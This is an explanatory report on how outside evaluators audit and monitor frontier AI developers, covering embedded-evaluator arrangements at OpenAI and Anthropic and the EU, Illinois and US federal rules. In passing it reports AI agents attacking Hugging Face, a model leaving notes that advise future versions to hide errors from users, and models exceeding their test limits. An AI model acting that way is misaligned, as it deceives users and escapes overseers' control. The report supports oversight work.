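| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The peak of current practice, and the recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of risks across the company | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
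| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than AAL-2 and a fuller examination of systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Some of METR's work since January goes beyond the usual AAL-1 audit. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could compare original transcripts with OpenAI's statements, and its reviews of monitoring systems at OpenAI and Anthropic covered more than the models. But each exercise covered a limited part of the company, and METR still had to take many facts on trust. This work fits roughly at AAL-1 with some features of AAL-2, though this is a judgement, since neither METR nor OpenAI published a rating for the investigation.

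The attack gives a good reason to move beyond AAL-1, because it shows that relying on a company's statements is risky even when nobody is lying. If an auditor had asked OpenAI's leaders in early July whether agents were coordinating in dangerous ways, the leaders could have honestly said they knew of no such problem. The auditor would have needed the alert records to find out that the company had overlooked something.

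Brundage and colleagues include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which could benefit from more demand for audits. They acknowledge that the top two levels need further research. It would be a mistake for a developer to promise AAL-4 now, or for a government to demand it as if auditors already knew how to provide it.

### Cost, staff and false alarms

METR used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models in its six days at the company, or about $67,000 a day. At that rate, monitoring one developer for a year would cost about $24 million before salaries. Routine monitoring should cost much less per day, because METR was analysing an exceptionally large incident very quickly. But someone would have to pay for it every year, and METR got its credits for free.

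Testing before release can delay a model's launch. Apollo points out that monitoring could avoid this delay, because outsiders can examine training while it is in progress. Developers could start by running an evaluator's tests on their own intermediate checkpoints and sharing the results, which takes less trust than giving outsiders the training data.

Skilled people may be harder to find than money. In the Hugging Face case, three experienced researchers could not read all the transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR saw no case of Sol lying in its analysis but wasn't confident it would have noticed. Using a different developer's model would reduce that risk but require sending sensitive transcripts to a competitor.

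More data may not make the results easier to interpret either. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a single model to a system to many interacting agents adds sources of variation.

False alarms would also take up staff time. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of 30,000 runs, staff have 300 false alarms to examine, which takes 150 hours at 30 minutes each. A less sensitive monitor would save time but miss more real problems. On 27 June, however, OpenAI had a real alarm and staff decided to let the test continue. An outside monitor could review a sample of the alarms that staff had dismissed. This would take less time than examining every alarm again, and it would check the kind of decision that failed in June.

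### Security and capture

Giving more people access to unreleased models and training data creates more opportunities for theft. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit in a few sentences, such as a training method. A developer can protect the first kind by keeping the data on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. It has to rely mostly on nondisclosure agreements for the second kind, because an evaluator can't forget what they have read.

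OpenAI disclosed in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside partners. This is a good reason for stricter controls when outsiders run dangerous models, but a much weaker reason to stop them from reading transcripts and alert records, which doesn't require running a model.

The remaining worry is capture, in which evaluators come to see things from the company's side. Someone who works with the same staff all year may find it harder to criticise them than a visitor would, and has more access to lose. METR acknowledged a version of this pressure in its report on the attack. It knew its conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its substantive claims.

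Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and people to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. Such rules would reduce conflicts of interest over money and jobs, but they wouldn't remove the pressure METR described. METR took no fee for the investigation, and the pressure came from the developer's freedom not to invite any outside evaluator next time. Developers would have much less of this influence if they couldn't end an evaluator's access after an unwelcome report.

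## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

An evaluator who works inside a developer can examine training runs, internal tools and incident records, which someone testing a finished model never sees. But the developer issues the evaluator's laptop, decides which systems it can open and sometimes chooses which employees the evaluator may talk to. Three arrangements from 2026 differ a lot in their terms. OpenAI tried one in the summer and announced a larger one in November, and Anthropic announced one with METR in October.

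### Two researchers at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI to review its system for monitoring AI agents. The review overlapped with their investigation of the Hugging Face attack but was separate from it. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and had them use its devices, which never left the premises, according to Reuters. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, so these precautions make sense.

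METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. When they published their findings on 22 October, their description of the system was three months old. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses they found in its working safeguards, but neither nonprofit had verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary 72 days after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose any redactions, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything.

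Keeping the details private is sensible, but a sentence such as "OpenAI removed two passages about how its monitors work" would not help an attacker. METR had been able to describe Anthropic's redactions at this level of detail in 2025. Both nonprofits said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Evaluators often need the information that companies most want to protect, such as the computing power used in a training run.

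On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks said the company had recently become more open in negotiations, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV.

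Six METR researchers now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The company encourages this, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information, or the architecture (internal design) of the models. Not seeing customer data seems harmless for most of METR's work, but the other two restrictions could matter more. If Anthropic investigated an incident through its lawyers, some of the results might be privileged. Architecture can affect whether a model reasons in readable text at all, and evaluators rely heavily on that text. METR may be able to answer many questions about incidents and architecture in other ways, but it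 can't inspect everything a senior employee could.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists as examples customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

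### Three tiers of evaluators

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge publicly |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

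SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. This is useful because METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report left that subject out. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, which it pays, and has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

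Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic thinks outside evaluators of frontier models should meet. They need the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model is pretending to be aligned. They need financial and operational independence from the developer. They also need access to information about how the developer trained the model and how its safeguards work, and they must be able to publish without prior restrictions.

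SecureBio's arrangement doesn't meet the condition on publishing. If a paragraph in a biology report could help someone build a weapon, Anthropic could redact that paragraph without having the right to block the whole report.

### What METR learned about Anthropic's pace

On 5 November METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report is good evidence of what an evaluator can learn with deep access, but it did not come out of the October arrangement. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the project had begun well before the arrangement and was separate from the embedded evaluators.

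METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. It had data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main results:

- Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.
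- On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered this number very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, where they estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. It also warned that the index might exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

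METR's figure for the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 times reported earlier in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic had finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders testing only public models could not have included them.

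METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*), which readers could not have discovered from that report alone.

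METR published its report seven days after the assessment ended, even though the report was awkward for Anthropic. The company planned to go public that month, and two months earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on developers to slow down. But fast progress may also appeal to investors, so the report's publication doesn't show how Anthropic would react to a finding that was bad for both its reputation and its share price.

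### What Anthropic removed from the report

This project's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's summary, the report also includes a table of the key evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

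The missing evidence matters because the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw it were unsure how to interpret it, and other experts might have read it differently. METR reported that it had seen no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times and had no confidence in that conclusion. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of these obstacles. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

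McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He may well be right, but the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies to a given passage.

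The October terms should allow fewer redactions of this kind, since the published examples of the permitted categories don't include training methods or computing power. But the categories may cover more than those examples, and Anthropic's October announcement described information about training and computing power as commercially sensitive. METR's first report under the new terms will show how narrow the categories are.

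The report put public pressure on Anthropic even with the redactions. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood under that policy.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced the first phase of its programme on 16 November. It divided the work among four organisations, which it calls embedded assessors:

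| Assessor | Task | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | The public, through two reports |
| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models during training, to help with monitoring, debugging and alignment | OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably test its monitoring again | OpenAI and the public |
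| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI and the public |

Depending on the task, the assessors get access to model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems or documentation, or talk with staff. OpenAI said the assessors could publish their findings after it redacted confidential information.

METR's task may be the most useful for understanding the events of the summer. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results on the tasks it attempts, so a badly designed reward can teach it to cheat. Within the run OpenAI chose, METR can set its own priorities, query checkpoints, read records of what the model did, and design experiments to bring out bad behaviour. It can also look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR could check for rewards like those OpenAI reported after the Hugging Face attack, which encouraged agents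 to probe systems outside their tasks. But OpenAI chose the run for its size, and it isn't necessarily one of those that produced the attackers.

Goodfire's work comes close to white-box testing, which no outside evaluator was known to have tried on a closed model as of January. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Such work could still make models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check because Goodfire reports mainly to the researchers whose work it is examining.

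### Apollo's four claims

Apollo has published the most detailed terms of the four. It plans to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims about subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developer:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
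4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

To assess the claim about training, Apollo can read the model's reasoning in reinforcement learning runs next to the rewards it received. If the model often gets a high reward for hiding a mistake from its user because the answer looks complete, training is teaching it to hide mistakes, even if nobody intended that. Apollo has reason to check for this because OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

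The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detectability. Finding no attempts at subversion in OpenAI's records would be reassuring only if the company's monitors would have recognised one. Apollo will cover these two claims and the one about tests in one report, and training incentives in another. Each report is to state Apollo's methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess.

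OpenAI has limited Apollo to the agreed claims, models and periods. It may withhold information that is technically impractical to provide, would create a security risk, or needs protection as intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it looks bad. It may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects what readers can judge.

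That is a good rule, but Apollo may have trouble enforcing it. An unflattering training record will often also contain intellectual property, so OpenAI could have both a legitimate reason and a bad one for withholding it. Apollo also couldn't complain about a withheld record unless it knew the record existed.

### Who may talk to the assessors?

Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule reduces the risk that someone who doesn't know the terms gives away a trade secret, but it also means unapproved employees can't privately tell Apollo that something is wrong.

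Apollo can't publish what even an approved employee says unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo could look for records of the gap. If it found none, it could ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not publish the account.

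Some check on what employees say is reasonable, because people misremember and may know only some of the facts. Official statements can also be wrong, and METR once found that Anthropic had misreported its own staff survey. The attestation rule gives OpenAI the most control over facts that leave no written record, such as a manager telling staff to ignore an alert. METR's proposal for private interviews would make it safer for employees to raise such things, but the evaluator would still have to confirm them.

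### The dispute over "employee-like access"

On 12 September, after Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same and give them "employee-like access". Critics said the November programme fell well short of that pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where they could have seen staff discussions. Her comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

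Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen good assessors, but he agreed that the programme didn't meet Altman's September pledge. He noted that OpenAI linked the work to its White House Accord commitments without mentioning that pledge.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question.

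Ahmad's defence is partly fair, because METR will get detailed records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which an ordinary employee might never see. But deep access to a few things is different from an employee's access, which includes being able to notice something unexpected and ask a colleague about it. Anthropic had shown a month earlier that a developer could come much closer to giving evaluators an employee's access. OpenAI describes November as a first phase, and although that phase doesn't fulfil its pledge, later ones may.

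### The October dismissals

Who may talk to evaluators was already a tense question because OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post and Wang's, in which she warned that colleagues who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be next. Balesni said he was told he had been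 speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the company's statement to The Wall Street Journal that they had broken "the trust essential to our work". OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but the public has not seen the evidence.

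The three wrote to OpenAI's leadership, urging it to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and let its safety staff talk openly with outsiders. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not pull back completely, since it named METR as an assessor six weeks later.

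The three may have broken the rules, and OpenAI may also have been glad to see them go. Either way, clear written rules about what staff may share with evaluators would help the remaining employees more than a general assurance that OpenAI supports openness. The approved list provides some clarity, but it does so by excluding most employees from discussions with evaluators.

### How the arrangements compare

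| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One monitoring system | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices | Four separate tasks, including training and internal use |
| Duration | Three weeks | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Choice of questions | Limited to the monitoring system | METR makes its own assessments | Agreed claims for Apollo, and METR's own priorities within one run |
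| Staff contact | Some technical staff | Employees may share information as with colleagues | Approved employees for Apollo |
| Publication | Broad summary, with redactions that the nonprofits could not independently disclose | No veto, and redactions that METR may criticise | Apollo reaches its own conclusions, but OpenAI may redact the evidence |

None of the three fully meets the four criteria for continuous independent monitoring: coverage, standing access, freedom to choose and freedom to report. The summer pilot at OpenAI was too short and narrow, and it had the weakest publication terms. It was of limited value to the public, but it gave OpenAI a chance to fix problems.

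OpenAI's first phase does better on coverage because it extends to training, but less well on assessors' freedom to choose what to examine. Each assessor has a defined task, so a problem that falls outside the four tasks may go unexamined. Apollo's reporting terms are a clear improvement on the summer pilot, mainly because Apollo can tell readers how redactions and refused attestations affected its conclusions. However, the access is not standing access, because it ends after four months.

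METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to passing all four tests. It covers the company's practices as well as its models, it isn't tied to a particular launch, and METR can publish without permission. It falls short on standing access, because Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

### Can six people audit a frontier developer?

Anthropic compared its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they affect the public. Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticise the arrangement, saying in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff, and processes that examiners have scrutinised for decades.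 METR's six people have to keep up with a company's internal risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results while designing their own evaluations.

Krell still prefers the arrangement to having none. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable, and he wants readers to treat the results as pilot results. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, was more enthusiastic and hoped such access would become standard among frontier developers.

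Apollo's team of six is large by the standards of earlier outside testing. It will have about 500 working days in total over four months, compared with at most 32 for the two researchers in the summer pilot. But six people are still few for the amount of material. Suppose a company has 500 incident reports and the evaluators have time to read 50, picked at random. They have only a 10% chance of reading any particular report, but if ten reports show the same problem, they have about a 65% chance of reading at least one of the ten. A small team is therefore much better at finding repeated problems than a serious problem that appears in only one report.

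Evaluators can improve these odds if employees tell them where to look. Anthropic's relatively open rules on staff contact are therefore more valuable than an extra evaluator or two, and OpenAI's approved list is a bigger handicap than it first appears.

The comparison with bank examiners has another problem, which more staff would not fix. Bank examiners work for a regulator and get their authority from the law, so a bank can't remove them after an unwelcome report. METR's researchers are at Anthropic because the company chose METR and invited them in. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their outside evaluators, which experts told Reuters raises doubts about the evaluators' independence.

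### Google, Meta and xAI

NPR reported that Google, Meta and xAI (under its newer name, SpaceXAI) also signed the White House Accord. An outside evaluator could provide the independent assessment pledged in the Accord without working inside the company.

Google and Meta have tried a less intrusive method by taking part in the pilot Frontier Risk Report. METR designed that exercise to assess each company as a whole and to be repeated periodically, whether or not a new model was coming out. Evaluators are less likely to stumble on a problem this way than by working inside a developer every day. But METR can put the same questions to several companies in the same month, which a team embedded in one of them can't do.

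## What do laws and standards now require?

METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, and no American law requires the company to renew that invitation. The strictest American law so far requires an outside audit of a company's compliance. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety policy and published what the law requires, whereas someone testing a model might check whether it can help a person grow a dangerous virus. A company could pass the audit while selling a dangerous model if its policy is weak, and could fail for publishing a document late even if its model is harmless.

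### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU comes closest to requiring outside tests of models. Its AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, but doesn't require an outsider to do the evaluation.

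Companies can sign the EU's July 2025 code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff, with two exemptions. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip the test if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one. In that case it has to allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

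The 20 days for the search are separate from the 20 business days that the code suggests for the testing itself. Few if any known access windows have lasted that long. There are only a few dozen evaluators worldwide, so a developer could use the second exemption in good faith.

The code asks for "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues say may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". They match these three standards to their own Access Levels, AL1 to AL3. If they are right, a developer could meet the lowest standard by giving testers black-box access and little information about training. This is their reading, not the Commission's, and they expect the standards to change.

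Signatories report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and include any available reports from outside evaluators. The public may get only a summary. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API (a software connection to the model) or to the source code. If the evaluation finds problems, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide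 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access is enough to incur a fine.

No evaluator who depends on an invitation has power comparable to the Commission's. But the Commission needs grounds to use that power, so it isn't a routine check before every launch. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so it probably wouldn't have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never intended to release.

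### Illinois and the annual audit

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law, unlike those of California and New York, requires an independent audit. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party every year to check its compliance.

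The company has to describe in its framework how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and it has to state in the report it publishes with a new model how far outside evaluators were involved. Neither rule clearly requires the company to let an outsider test anything. If a company commits in its framework to two weeks of outside biology tests but gives the evaluators three days, the auditor should report a deviation. The auditor may have nothing to report if the company commits only to consulting outsiders "where appropriate".

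The Washington Examiner's headline, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, is therefore slightly misleading. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) more accurately describes a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work as intended. An audit of internal controls is still useful because it might find weaknesses that a model test would not, such as the one at OpenAI, where staff let a test continue despite an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

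The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The findings still reach the public through the company, but it must now publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. It must also describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows, which METR and Redwood could not do independently after their summer review at OpenAI. The state agency and the attorney general also get a redacted copy, so they may not be able to judge whether the company removed too much.

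A company can still release a model after a bad audit. If it breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so a damaging public audit may worry it more than the fine.

The company chooses and pays its auditor. The payment can't depend on the findings, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act doesn't define that term. The term seems clearly to include shares, but it is less clear whether it includes a joint business group like the one between Anthropic and Accenture.

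The Act protects employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. This protection does not extend to reports made to outside evaluators or auditors. An employee in the position of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October could take a concern to the attorney general with this protection, but would not have it if they went to METR.

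### California and New York

California has started by setting requirements for evaluators. According to Kalkar and colleagues, SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations, expert bodies that assess AI systems against set criteria. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

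These laws could make it easier to tell qualified evaluators from firms that only claim to be qualified. They don't create demand for evaluations, though insurers or large customers might by asking for a designated evaluator. Connecticut offers companies a more direct incentive. Its pilot programme, with up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), lets companies that pass use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

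New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act shares a regulatory template with Illinois's law and with SB 53, California's earlier transparency law. The New York act requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to pay for an outside audit or submit a model for testing.

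### The proposed FRONTIER Act

A bill in the US Congress would go further than any of the state laws. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's duties increase with the developer's size.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. It would apply to developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed IVO, which would work as follows:

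1. The IVO gets timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and assesses the company continuously, including its internal use of models.
2. At least every six months, it sends a report to the Department of Commerce and the developer at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether its plan is adequate.
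4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. Commerce can see the full version and review redactions that officials consider too broad.
5. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

This would be much closer to continuous independent monitoring than a yearly audit is. The government would get the findings without waiting for the developer's approval, and could order an extra assessment after a serious incident. The federal bill also counts any loss of control of a model as a critical incident, while Illinois's corresponding category requires death or injury. The Hugging Face attack would therefore be easier to classify as critical under the federal bill.

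An IVO would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, whereas a compliance auditor checks whether the company kept its promises. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two equally dangerous models could therefore get different verdicts because one was more useful, and there is no agreed way to weigh new medicines against a small chance of a pandemic.

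The bill is also vague about what happens after an ordinary bad result. The developer must describe its corrective actions, and it faces penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the reporting and access rules. But the main text doesn't clearly require it to carry out the IVO's recommendations. Commerce could require this in later regulations.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, notes that the bill would stop states from passing new laws on frontier AI transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. If federal enforcement were weak, states would have less room to respond.

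LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no progress since the bill went to House committees on 23 July. Democrats take control of the House in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse with the old Congress, but Trahan and other Democrats could reintroduce this one.

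| Rule | Who it covers | What outsiders check, and how often | Access | Who sees the result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of models with systemic risk | The model, at release under the code (with exemptions) or when the Commission has grounds | "Appropriate" under the code, API or source code for the Commission | AI Office, sometimes a public summary | Restriction or withdrawal, fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
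| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance, yearly from 2028 | Materials reasonably necessary | The public and the state, with redactions | Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Evaluators and auditors | No required check of developers | None required | No required report | No penalty for the developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | No required outside audit or test | None required | No required outside report | No outside result to act on |
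| FRONTIER Act, audit (proposed) | Large developers | Compliance, yearly | Records, staff and systems | The public and officials, with redactions | Penalties up to $1 million a day for violations |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO (proposed) | Very large developers | Adequacy of safeguards, at least every six months | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Commerce in full, the public with redactions | Corrective plan, or an emergency order if the risk is imminent |

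### AEF-1 and the White House Accord

The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, covers some of the same ground by setting minimum operating conditions for any outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access required should thus depend on what is being tested, so an evaluator looking for hidden knowledge inside a model would need more access than one measuring how often it refuses a request. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither AEF-1 nor the EU code specifies when each kind of access is necessary.

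Kalkar and colleagues also recommend that evaluators withdraw if they or their immediate family hold shares in the company they are assessing, a rule that comes from the group led by Conrad Stosz, which wrote AEF-1. But developers don't have to accept AEF-1's conditions. The standard sets no timetable for testing a company's models and carries no legal penalty for a bad result. It will matter most if contracts or laws refer to it.

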